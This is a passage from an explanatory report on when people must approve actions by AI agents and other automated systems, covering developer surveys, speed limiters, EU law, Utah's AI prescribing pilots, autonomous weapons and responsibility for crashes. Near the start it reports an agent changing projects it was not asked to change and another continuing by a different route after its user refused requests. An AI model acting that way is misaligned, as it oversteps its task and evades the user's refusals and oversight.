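| Would never allow access to sensitive data | 61.7% |
| Would never allow access to email or other personal information | 58.9% |
| Would never allow full administrator access | 56.1% |
| Would never allow deletion of files | 23.4% |

Most of these answers concern danger, but two-thirds of respondents also cared whether a request fitted the task. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project. The agent also changed other projects, which it had permission to do but had not been asked to do.

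Wu and colleagues found the same concern when they asked developers why they had interrupted their agents. The most common reasons were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than requested (51%). Only 34% had stepped in because the agent was about to run a risky command. When asked when an agent should check with them, 65% chose changes to critical or security-sensitive code and 57% chose ambiguous instructions. Asking for approval only before dangerous commands would therefore miss many of the situations in which developers want to be consulted.

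A refusal can also be ambiguous. Another interviewee refused several requests from an agent, which then stopped asking and carried on by a different route. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new route respected the refusals. Someone who won't let an agent read a password file may be happy for it to find another solution, or may object to anything that needs the password, and a yes-or-no prompt doesn't show which.

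Only a minority of users want to approve every action. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 22.4% refused blanket permission and preferred to be asked each time, while 56.1% wanted finer control over what agents can reach and 57.9% wanted a lasting record of what agents had done. Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them willing to grant agents more autonomy, an open question that drew 175 usable answers. Two-thirds wanted agents to be more reliable, and 59% asked for at least one of three other things: agents that work within set limits (34%), show what they are doing and why (35%), or make mistakes easy to contain or undo (19%). One developer wanted to decide what the agent could access, change or delete "without having to supervise every action".

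That developer is asking for a well-designed standing permission. It is hard to say how many others want the same, because the question about autonomy prompts people to name conditions. Wu and colleagues also asked developers what one thing they would fix or add. Of the 90 who answered both questions, 32% mentioned limits when asked about autonomy, but only 12% did when asked about improvements in general.

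### Differences between people and between tasks

Developers disagree about how much an agent should do alone. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 53% gave agents high autonomy in testing and 34% in planning, but some closely supervised even testing and others let agents plan independently. Stable differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in autonomy, and average differences between activities explained 2.1%.

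The task can matter a great deal to individual developers even if it has little effect on the averages. One developer may trust an agent with tests but not with documentation, and another may do the reverse, so their choices cancel out. The remaining 70% includes these individual patterns, along with measurement error.

In *You Shall Not Pass!*, Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026) studied what 448 Microsoft developers would accept from AI, rather than what they already allow. They asked where developers wanted AI to play the biggest role over the next one to three years, and which parts of their work they did not want it to handle. They did not mention approval in either question. Three AI models used fixed rules to sort the 1,535 answers into five levels of autonomy, and two researchers who classified a sample by hand largely agreed with them.

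The median answer was that AI may do the work, but the result takes effect only after the developer signs off. Of all answers, 74% were at or below that level of autonomy, 10% accepted AI that acts unless the developer vetoes it, and 16% accepted full automation. The researchers put ambiguous answers, about 8% of the total, at the lower of two possible levels, so the preference for approval may look slightly stronger than it is.

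Developers would let AI do more in some kinds of work than in others. For design and for work with people, such as mentoring, the median answer allowed AI only to make suggestions. Developers who felt accountable for a task were less likely to let AI produce the work. Those who saw a task as part of their professional identity were less likely to make their sign-off optional, while those who found it demanding were more likely to. This is a problem for anyone relying on approval as a safeguard, because demanding work may most need a careful check.

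Here too, people differed in ways that their tasks didn't explain. All the factors that Choudhuri and colleagues measured, including the type of work, accounted for about 7% of the variation in accepted autonomy, and other stable differences between developers accounted for another 42%. These differences are a reason to let people choose their own settings. But a careless setting on one laptop can lead to a colleague's work being deleted, so Wu and colleagues recommend that teams agree on permissions together.

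The Microsoft developers answered before today's agents existed. *To Copilot and Beyond* (2026) describes a July 2025 survey of 860 Microsoft developers, out of 8,000 invited. Choudhuri and colleagues also invited 8,000 people and had 860 left after removing incomplete and careless responses and people with no experience of AI, so this is almost certainly the same survey. They then dropped 412 people whose written answers had no substance, which left 448, or 5.6% of those invited.

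### Whether an override is enough

*The adoption and application of Intelligent Speed Assistance by private motorists* (Day, Norman and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 40 British drivers, half of whom had a car that could hold itself to the speed limit. Most would happily buy such a car as long as they could override the system and turn it off, and most opposed any rule that would take those options away. They wanted to be able to escape a hazard, overtake quickly or correct the system's mistakes. One man's car sometimes read speed signs on the backs of lorries and slowed from 70 to 50 miles an hour.

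They also had reasons other than safety, and about a quarter defended their own speeding on quiet, clear roads. *Understanding intentions to override intelligent speed assistance prior to widespread availability* found the same mixture of reasons among 121 drivers with little experience of the technology. Their attitudes to overriding it reflected beliefs about avoiding crashes, shorter journeys and the pleasure of driving fast.

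Many of the interviewed drivers recognised that an override would make limiters less useful against people who speed on purpose. Day and colleagues cite an estimate that limiters could reduce serious road injuries by up to 29% if every car used them, but by 12% if drivers could choose whether to use them. The override that makes limiters acceptable would therefore sacrifice more than half of the benefit, much of which would go to people outside the car.

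Many American drivers want more than the ability to override a system. *ISA in the USA?* (Reagan and Cicchino, 2024) surveyed 1,802 drivers and randomly assigned each to read about one of three types of intelligent speed assistance: a warning, an accelerator pedal that pushes back against the foot, or a limiter that stops the car from accelerating further. Drivers could turn off any of them for a trip, and could override the pedal or the limiter by pressing a button or pushing the accelerator harder.

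| Drivers who agreed | Warning | Pedal | Limiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system would be acceptable | 63.8% | 50.0% | 51.5% |
| They would keep it turned on | 60.6% | 47.9% | 44.8% |
| Acceptable at 1–2 mph over the limit | 33.2% | 30.2% | 24.8% |
| Acceptable at 5 mph over | 52.4% | 39.1% | 33.5% |
| Acceptable at 10 mph over | 79.2% | 57.7% | 54.4% |

How far over the limit drivers were when the system stepped in mattered at least as much as what it did. More drivers accepted a limiter that acted at 10 mph over the limit than a warning at 1–2 mph over. Those who objected to early warnings probably disliked being nagged or considered a small margin over the limit normal. They can't have been objecting to a loss of control over the car, because a warning leaves every decision to the driver.

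Reagan and Cicchino report that drivers rated the warning higher for general acceptability, but that the difference was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for other answers. Those answers included how useful drivers thought the system would be, having read about it. Adjusting for usefulness removes part of the difference the survey was designed to find, so the unadjusted figures are the better guide.

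The American survey can't show how much drivers valued the override, because every version included one. Research on home cooling gives a better idea. *Promoting acceptance of direct load control programs in the United States* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2018) surveyed 1,482 US residents about letting a power company control their air conditioning in summer. Half would accept this with no conditions. Offering $30 raised acceptance, and offering an override raised it more.

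People may also accept outside control without an explicit promise of an override, if the terms are good. Fell (2016), in *Taking Charge*, showed each of 2,002 British bill-payers one of five electricity tariffs. A tariff that let the supplier control their heating within limits was more popular than tariffs whose price changed with the time of day. But that tariff offered a discount of about 14% on every unit, probably more than a real supplier could afford, and Fell didn't test versions with and without an override. In a later field trial with heat pumps, an override that worked properly was important.

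In two surveys, more Americans were willing to adjust their own heating or cooling than to let their energy provider do it, but the share willing to hand over control was nearly twice as high in one survey as in the other. T&D World's *SECC survey finds strong consumer interest in winter demand response programs* reports that 79% of 2,083 American adults would probably adjust their own heating for a small payment, and 59% would let the energy provider do it. When SECC asked about cooling in 2023, the figures were 60% and 31%, according to Energy Central's *Do Americans want winter demand response*.

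### Approval compared with being told afterwards

In 2005, Spiekermann had 3,675 people online and 200 on paper read about four imagined devices: a fridge that orders food, a desk that sets up its own webcam, a car that keeps to the speed limit and a car that books its own servicing. She randomly assigned participants to versions in which the device either waited for approval (level 5 on the ten-level scale) or acted and then informed its owner (level 7).

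In the online sample, people who read the approval versions felt more in control and liked the devices more. But the differences in liking were tiny, with correlations between 0.06 and 0.10, where 0.1 conventionally counts as small. The differences in intended use were no larger. In the paper sample, which resembled the German population more closely, approval made a statistically significant difference to intended use only for the car that booked its own servicing.

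The speed scenario is a poor test of approval, because in its high-control version the car only advised braking and left the driver to do it, so the car had no action for the driver to approve. The scenario also produced by far the largest difference in how much control people felt they had, so the effect of approval alone is probably smaller still.

These results seem to conflict with another of Spiekermann's studies, in which 266 people rated similar devices and those who felt more in control liked them more. That study measured people's feeling of control, and she notes that some people may feel in control of most things and also like most things. The randomised comparison is better evidence of what a designer would gain by adding a request for approval, but its participants only read about a fridge that asks before ordering and didn't have to answer its requests repeatedly.

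### Stated wishes and actual behaviour

Car owners' behaviour only partly matches the enthusiasm for a system they can switch off. Of the 20 drivers in Britain who had speed assistance, six kept it on all the time, 11 used it for particular journeys and three never used it. In a road trial that Day and colleagues cite, drivers overrode the limiter 16% of the time in 70 mph zones and 13% of the time in 20 mph zones. Drivers usually justify the override by pointing to emergencies, which can't be common enough to explain these rates.

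People may ask to approve an AI agent's actions and then do so poorly. Salerno and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Those who could write standing rules in advance mostly chose to have the agent ask them. Yet most of the actions that went beyond what the user wanted went ahead because a person had explicitly approved them.

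People's accounts of their own attention are unreliable too. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, but 70.1% said elsewhere in the survey that they paid close attention to permissions. About three-quarters said they checked requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully than others. Most of the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a plainly dangerous command, but they were a different group, so this doesn't prove that the survey respondents were wrong about themselves. Researchers could test this by asking people how carefully they read prompts and then planting a bad one.

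Recruitment can also distort the answers. Wu and colleagues offered $6 for a valid response, received 583 submissions and kept 203. They discarded 251 because people had finished too quickly, and five because the answers disclosed that the respondent was a bot or a language model. Salerno and colleagues recruited through professional contacts and social media, which may attract people with strong views about permissions. Spiekermann's online volunteers were mostly well-educated men, and they felt less in control of the same devices than the people who answered on paper.

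Another weakness of hypothetical questions is that people's wishes can change once they own the machine. Most of the British drivers who had speed assistance said it hadn't been a priority when they bought the car, but after using it, about half of them said they would look for it in their next one.

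## Where rules require a person's approval

Many drivers want to be able to override speed assistance, and European Union law lets them. Regulation 2019/2144 has made such systems compulsory in all new cars since July 2024. Carmakers may choose a system that warns the driver, pushes back on the pedal or slows the car, but they must let the driver exceed the speed it prompts and switch it off. The system comes back on the next time the driver starts the car.

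The same regulation makes automatic emergency braking compulsory. The driver can override the braking too, but switching the system off must take a sequence of actions, which makes it hard to do by accident.

### Lane changes

UN Regulation 79, on steering, distinguishes three ways for a car to change lanes by itself. In category C, the driver orders each lane change. In category D, the car proposes a lane change and waits for the driver to confirm it. In category E, the driver switches the system on, and the car then keeps finding and making lane changes without further confirmation. The regulation defined all three but contained detailed requirements only for category C.

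*UN Regulation No 171* (2024), issued by the UN's Economic Commission for Europe, covers systems that steer and control speed while the driver supervises (SAE Level 2). If the driver initiates a manoeuvre, the car only assists, and the driver must make sure the manoeuvre is legal. If the system initiates one, its maker must have designed the system to follow national traffic rules. The driver remains responsible in both cases.

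The original version mentioned system-initiated manoeuvres before there was any procedure for approving them. A later amendment deleted such mentions, apparently from that version, because readers might have taken them as permission. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, countries adopted the deletion by 41 votes to none. Meanwhile, a first major revision, the "01 series", provided for system-initiated manoeuvres. It also let cars skip some requests for the driver to put her hands on the wheel (GlobalAutoRegs, 2024). A draft 02 series, which went forward for a vote in June 2026, would extend system-initiated manoeuvres to roads other than motorways.

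The rules have moved from requiring the driver's order or confirmation towards accepting her supervision, but not because anyone had shown that supervision was safe enough. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) includes the minutes of a January meeting at which China's representative asked whether there was evidence that the earlier versions were safe. The chair of the drafting group replied that each revision added new uses and was not meant to fix safety problems. This reply explains why the revisions came so quickly but doesn't answer the question. Norway's representative worried that the draft would bring these systems too close to fully automated driving.

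Regulation 171 relies on the car to check that the driver is supervising. The car must monitor her hands, her eyes or both, warn her if she seems disengaged, and stop if she doesn't respond. According to the regulation's introduction, drivers tend to supervise less as a system gets better, and monitoring can't directly detect a driver who is looking at the road but thinking about something else.

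### Overseers under the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, overseers must be able to monitor the system, interpret its output, override it, and halt it with a stop button or something similar, while staying aware that they may rely on it too much. These rules require supervision, so a bank could comply without anyone approving individual outputs, provided that a competent person was watching and could step in.

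The Act is much stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. This is because a wrong match can have significant consequences for the person identified, according to a recital reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

The recital allows both checkers to come from the same organisation, and one of them may be the system's operator. If both look at the same two blurred photographs, they may well make the same mistake, as pilots do when they share a misunderstanding. EU or national law can also waive the requirement as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where a wrong match may do the most harm.

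These duties were due to start applying in August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

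### Consent to a decision by machine

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an older EU law, requires more than supervision for some decisions. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. For example, a lender may let software refuse an online loan application without human involvement only if this is necessary for a contract with the applicant, a law authorises it, or the applicant has given explicit consent.

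Consent here differs from approval because the applicant agrees to let a machine decide before she knows what it will decide. Whether the lender relies on her consent or on the contract, she has the right to have a person at the lender intervene, to give her side of the case and to contest the decision. Her consent must be freely given, which is hard to show if the lender offers no other way to apply.

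The lender can avoid Article 22 by having a person make the decision. European data protection authorities have advised that this person must have the authority and competence to change the outcome, and that token involvement isn't enough. A clerk who confirmed every refusal without reading it would fail that test, but the lender's files might look the same as if she had read them. The EU's Court of Justice closed another loophole in 2023, when it held that a credit agency's automated score can itself count as the decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

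### Utah's prescribing pilot

On 5 October 2026, the company Nolla Health began offering acne prescriptions written by AI to adults in Utah. The state had set aside its requirement for a licensed prescriber for the one-year pilot. Patients photograph their faces and enter their medical history, and the software grades the acne and chooses among eight creams and gels. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) describes how a physician's part shrinks in three stages:

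| Patients | What a physician does |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription before it goes out. |
| Next 400 | Reviews every prescription afterwards, once a week. |
| From then on | Checks at least 10% of prescriptions, once a month. |

Becker's Hospital Review reported that the final check would be weekly, but the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* also describes it as monthly. The office adds that two physicians must independently approve each prescription in the first stage. To leave that stage, the software's decisions must match the physicians' at least 95% of the time, and it must never miss a "hard stop", a condition such as pregnancy that requires it to refuse or hand over the case. After a severe adverse event, a physician must again review every prescription.

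Reviewing prescriptions afterwards makes sense for acne creams, because a patient who gets the wrong one will probably suffer only a few days of redness or peeling. But 100 patients may be too few to justify the change, because even if none of them suffered serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as about 3%. In the last stage, the monthly check has up to a 90% chance of missing a single bad prescription, so the system depends heavily on patients reporting problems.

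A tired physician who approved everything would give the software a perfect agreement rate, and the software would then gain more autonomy because nobody had checked it properly. Requiring two independent physicians reduces this risk, and planting a few wrong prescriptions among the real ones would show by how much.

Three of Utah's other pilots only renew existing prescriptions, yet some have a longer trial. For psychiatric drugs, a physician must approve the company Legion's first 250 requests and review the next 1,000 afterwards. The Utah Office of AI Policy requires agreement above 98% in the first stage and above 99% in the second. Starting a treatment is usually a bigger decision than continuing one, but the office evidently gave more weight to the damage a mistake could do, which can be much greater with a psychiatric drug than with acne cream.

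The state's first pilot, with the company Doctronic, caused a dispute. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote in April that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made, and urged the state to suspend the programme. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) pointed out that a physician was still reviewing every renewal. The state kept the programme but removed two drugs, one of them the heart medicine flecainide. It also tightened the condition for reducing review, from 250 prescriptions in total to 250 in each group of medicines. This is an improvement, because correct renewals of one kind of drug are poor evidence of how the system will handle another.

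About three months into the Doctronic pilot, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. But a practitioner was still authorising every request, so the lack of reports couldn't show how safe the software would be without a practitioner.

### Weapons that select their own targets

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), classifies weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. It may find and track candidates, decide when to fire and steer itself to the target. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development,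 fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) notes that this category includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override.

The Department of Defense directive therefore distinguishes weapons that need a person's approval of a target from those that act under supervision or fully independently. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require approval of targets. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, pointed out before the 2023 revision that the policy had never required a "human in the loop". Most proposals for autonomous weapons must instead pass a review by senior officials. Supervised weapons that defend a crewed ship or base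 against sudden or massed attacks are exempt from that review, because an operator might not have time to approve each shot at an incoming missile.

Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* observes that some weapons could select targets themselves and count as semi-autonomous only because policy forbids them to. The operator's approval is then required only by an order, which a commander can change much faster than the weapon could be redesigned.

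The policy may soon change. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, but no replacement appears to have been published by early December. In April, the military had already revised its manual on choosing targets. The manual describes current practice as a person initiating actions and anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The manual cites the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress in AI as reasons. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. That may be true of present practice, but the directive doesn't guarantee it.

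Weapons projects also don't reliably follow written guidance. In October, the US Government Accountability Office published a survey of officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system once it was in use, and four said their system's requirements didn't align with the department's principles for responsible AI. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) adds that some projects were at an early stage and that the principles come from a memo, which is weaker than a formal instruction.

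### Payments by AI agents

The EU's payment rules come closest to requiring approval in the strict sense. Under the second Payment Services Directive, a customer who makes an electronic payment must normally identify herself with at least two of something she knows, such as a password, something she has, such as her phone, and something she is, such as a fingerprint. For an online payment, her bank must also show her the amount and the payee and tie the authentication to both, so that it fails if a thief changes either one.

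Payment companies may skip this step for certain payments. They can exempt online payments of up to €30, within a limit on the number made in a row or their total value. They can also exempt repeated payments of the same amount to the same payee, and payments to payees the customer has marked as trusted, both of which are standing permissions. Larger payments can be exempt if the company's fraud rate is low enough. For cards, the rate must be no higher than 0.13% for payments up to €100, 0.06% up to €250 and 0.01% up to €500. At those maximum amounts and rates, the company avoids interrupting the customer for an expected fraud loss of only 13, 15 and 5 cents a payment.

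An AI agent can comply with these rules by filling a basket and then asking its user to authenticate the payment. Complying is harder when she wants the agent to buy without her. If she tells it to buy two concert tickets for under €80 each as soon as they go on sale, she can't authenticate the exact amount and payee because neither is known yet. The rules let a hotel guest authenticate a maximum amount in advance, but the guest knows which hotel will take the money.

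Companies are trying to handle approval for agents' purchases with signed instructions. In the Agent Payments Protocol that Google announced in September 2025, a user who is present signs the final shopping basket. A user who will be absent signs her instructions beforehand, including limits on price and timing, and the agent may buy when those conditions are met. Visa and Mastercard have introduced digital stand-ins for card numbers that an agent can use only within limits the customer has set.

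This kind of signature is good evidence of what the user asked for, but it doesn't show that the purchase matched her request. An agent could stay under €80 and still buy tickets for the wrong night. It is also doubtful whether signing a spending limit satisfies a law that ties each authentication to an amount and a payee. These protocols are industry standards and can't change what the law requires.

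### What determines how much the rules demand

| Machine's action | What the rules require | Can anyone undo it? | Is there time to ask? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paying online | Approval, with exceptions | Often, by a refund | Usually |
| Acting on a remote face match | Approval by two people, with exceptions | Not always | Usually |
| Refusing a loan | A human decision, or one of three legal grounds | Usually | Yes |
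| Prescribing acne cream | Approval at first, then later review | Usually | Yes |
| Changing lanes (01 series) | Supervision | Not after a crash | A few seconds |
| Braking in an emergency | Ability to override | Usually | No |
| Selecting a military target | "Appropriate" human judgment | No | Sometimes |

Within a single field, whether the rules require a person's approval depends mostly on how severe a mistake would be and how hard it would be to undo. Utah's Office of AI Policy applies this principle explicitly, becoming less willing to test a use as the possible harm becomes greater and harder to reverse. European banks may skip authentication for small payments, but for large ones only if they have a very good record on fraud. A second person checks biometric matches because acting on a wrong match can deprive someone of their freedom.

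Lack of time is the usual reason for not requiring a person's approval. It is most convincing when outside events set the deadline, as when a child runs into the road or a missile approaches a ship. It is weaker as a reason to automate an attack that a commander could delay, and weaker still if each side automates mainly because it expects the other to do so, since automation then creates much of the time pressure.

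Some fields require a person's approval for less serious actions than other fields allow without it. A European who buys a €40 jumper online will normally have to approve the payment, even though she could return the jumper, but her car may be able to pull out in front of a lorry without her approval. Part of the reason is that a shopper can safely spend ten seconds on her phone and a driver can't. Another is probably that each regulator starts from the practice in its own field.

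The Pentagon's own rules are inconsistent in a similar way. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that, since September 2026, a person has had to review and approve any AI-generated change to software functions critical to safety or security. No equivalent rule requires a person to approve each target. This makes some sense, because a bad change to the code could affect every weapon that runs it, and a reviewer has time to read it. But a strike on the wrong building can't be corrected, while a programmer's mistake often can be before anyone fires the weapon.

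Governments have also given themselves the most freedom. The AI Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes, and it allows exceptions to its two-person check for police and border guards. Once the check takes effect, a stadium that uses face recognition to spot banned football fans will need two people to confirm a match before turning anyone away. If national law exempts them, police using the same software to find a suspect may need only one person to confirm a match, or none.

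## Who is responsible for the outcome

Rules that require approval are often meant to assign responsibility as well as catch errors. If a physician in Utah signs a prescription that software has written, the patient knows who answers for it. The reasoning is that the machine only proposed and the person decided, so the person is responsible. But experiments with planted errors show that people often approve proposals they haven't understood, and it isn't obvious how responsible they are for the outcome when they do.

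Being responsible for a harm can mean deserving blame for it, owing money for it, or owing the victim an explanation. These usually occur together, but a haulage firm may have to pay for damage that nobody at the firm could have prevented. A user's approval could therefore determine who must pay for a harm but leave open who is to blame.

### Machines that nobody fully controls

A person is responsible for an outcome only if she had control over it, according to Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004). She must know the relevant facts, be free to decide and have real alternatives. With an ordinary product, the maker passes control to the user through the operating manual, which states what the product will do. For example, the user is responsible if a candle burns the house down during normal use, but the maker is responsible if the candle explodes.

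Machines that keep learning after they leave the factory don't fit this arrangement. Matthias imagines an office lift that learns traffic patterns by trial and error and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. He misses a meeting, which costs a lot of money. The maker couldn't have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings in use, and learning by trial and error unavoidably involves errors. Matthias concludes that nobody had enough control to be responsible, and calls this the responsibility gap.

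Matthias rejects expert approval as a way to close the gap. In a footnote about software that diagnoses lung cancer, he considers having a human expert verify each diagnosis and accept responsibility for it. He objects that the software is meant for places that have no expert, and adds that if every machine could have an expert to control it, nobody would need the machine.

That conclusion is too hasty, because checking an answer can take much less time than producing one, and Utah's pilots use physicians as checkers. But the footnote is right that approval closes the gap only if the approver can judge the proposal. If a clinic without a pathologist has its receptionist press "confirm", it has a record of who approved the proposal but no more control than before.

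There are good replies to the rest of Matthias's argument. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin is responsible for the result, and a company that sells a lift knowing it will make mistakes can be held responsible for that choice. Matthias concedes that a maker might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warning, but treats this as a separate point. It seems closer to the main one, because even if nobody could foresee the particular half hour when someone was stranded, the maker could foresee that the lift would sometimes strand people and could have limited how long. This reply is weaker when nobody had reason to expect that kind of harm.

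Matthias also treats moral and legal responsibility together, although a court can make a company pay without proof that it did anything wrong. The payment compensates the victim but doesn't settle who is to blame. Some gaps in responsibility do little harm. In another of his examples, a technician steering a Mars vehicle through a sandstorm, with a 20-minute signal delay, loses it in a hole. Most people would call that an accident and blame nobody. A gap is more worrying if somebody could have prevented the harm but didn't bother, knowing that no one would hold them responsible.

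### Operators who absorb the blame

The opposite mistake is to blame someone who had little control. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash. A car's crumple zone protects the driver, but an operator who serves as a "moral crumple zone" protects the technology's reputation by taking the blame.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level in the reactor, so the operators judged it from another tank, which stayed full. Believing there was too much water, they shut off the emergency pumps that had started automatically. They could overrule the machine, but because they had the wrong information, doing so made the accident worse. Within two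 weeks, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* attributed the accident mainly to human error.

Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people aboard, after a misleading stall warning confronted its pilots. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the automation handed over control, and one pilot raised the nose until the aircraft stalled. The angle became so steep that the computer rejected the reading and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning returned. Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but American news reports focused on the crew.

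Elish accepts that the operators' mistakes contributed to both accidents. Her concept describes who tends to be blamed, and deciding who should be blamed requires a separate argument. She gives the Therac-25 as a counterexample. In the 1980s, this radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses while its screen showed that it had delivered no dose, and the press blamed the computer. The technicians could not see the fault, and the cause emerged slowly. In the other two cases, the operators had alarms in front of them, which made it easy to say that they should have known.

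If Elish is right about this difference, approval prompts could increase the unfairness. A prompt gives the user a warning of sorts and gives the company a record that she dismissed it. The record is the same whether the prompt described the danger or showed only a script's name.

### Meaningful control

Campaigners and governments have asked for "meaningful human control" over weapons without agreeing on what the phrase means. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) base a definition on a theory from the philosophy of free will. Under this theory, a person is responsible for an action if it came from a way of deciding that responds to reasons and is her own. They extend the theory to cases where the way of deciding includes a machine, and derive two conditions for meaningful human control.

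Under the "tracking" condition, the system must respond to the relevant facts and moral reasons of the people behind it. Behaving well by chance isn't enough, because the system must also be one that would have behaved differently if those facts or reasons had been different. Software that learned to tell wolves from huskies by looking for snow in the background fails this condition, even though it gave the right answers until someone showed it a husky in the snow. A heating controller that lowers the temperature every evening when heating is expensive fails in the same way, because it would do so whether or not a sick grandmother was staying.

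The "tracing" condition requires that the outcome be traceable to at least one person involved in designing or operating the system. A drunk driver may be incapable of driving properly at the moment of a crash, but responsibility traces back to the decision to drink. Similarly, if an operator faces an impossible task through no fault of her own, responsibility traces back to whoever put her in that position.

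On this account, approval is not enough for control, since a person may press a button by reflex when a light comes on. Approval doesn't seem to be necessary for control either. Auto GCAS, a system on fighter aircraft, pulls the plane up without the pilot's approval, but the pilot and the designers share the reasons for doing so, and the designers can explain every rule the system follows.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven leave open whose reasons count, and acknowledge that people will disagree about this. A tracker in a van may respond perfectly to the employer's reasons and not at all to the driver's. The tracing condition also requires only that someone is responsible. Courts and investigators usually have to divide responsibility among several people, and the condition gives no way to do that.

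### A minute to decide

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. A Patriot battery can either wait for its operator to approve each launch or fire unless the operator vetoes the launch.

The British inquiry into the Tornado's loss found that the battery's computer had classified the aircraft as a missile designed to home in on radars. The aircraft's friend-or-foe signal wasn't getting through, and the battery's communications equipment hadn't arrived, so the crew had limited information about the surrounding air traffic. They had about a minute to decide, and their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. According to the inquiry, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as it changed course if the crew had held fire. In a 2006 article on accountability,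 Cummings wrote that Patriot operators had only ten seconds to veto the computer's decision.

Even a full minute would have helped the crew little, because the screen showed a missile, they had little else to check it against, and waiting seemed to risk their own deaths. Much of the responsibility therefore lies with the people who wrote the classification rules, designed the training and sent the battery into action without its communications. The US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reached a similar view of the system in 2005. It found the Patriot's operation largely automatic and recommended giving operators more control, along with better software, displays and training.

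### The Uber test car

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car acted without requesting approval. The operator in the driver's seat, Rafaela Vasquez, was supposed to watch the road and take over if necessary, but she was looking down towards her phone. Bus & Motorcoach News quotes investigators' findings that the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. The Volvo's own emergency braking might have stopped the car, but it didn't work while Uber's software was driving.

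In its *Highway Accident Report*, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. It also criticised Uber's assessment of risks and supervision of operators. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one less than five months before the crash, and that the unit running the tests had no separate safety division or formal safety plan. Uber told the NTSB that revised software would have started braking the car more than four seconds before the impact.

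Prosecutors found no basis in 2019 for charging Uber. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years' probation. Before she was charged, Elish had noted how quickly attention moved to the operator. Within days of the crash, the local police chief had suggested that Uber was probably not at fault.

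Still, Vasquez only partly fits the idea of a crumple zone. She had a clear task and the means to do it, and the trip had lasted just 19 minutes, so tedium is a weaker excuse than it would be after hours at the wheel. The main unfairness is that she was the only one who answered for the death in a criminal court, though either she or Uber could have prevented it. Negligence is much easier to prove against a person on video than against a company whose decisions were spread over many people and months.

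### The Florida verdict

In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S near his home in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot, a Level 2 system, switched on. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a stop sign at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked Chevrolet, which struck two people standing nearby. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

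*Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), a pre-trial ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, describes in unusual detail what each side knew. McGee admitted that watching for stop signs was his job. If he had looked up, he could have seen the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, which at that speed gave him about 11 seconds. He was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's 45 mph limit for that kind of road, and the car had displayed a warning that its cruise control would not brake.

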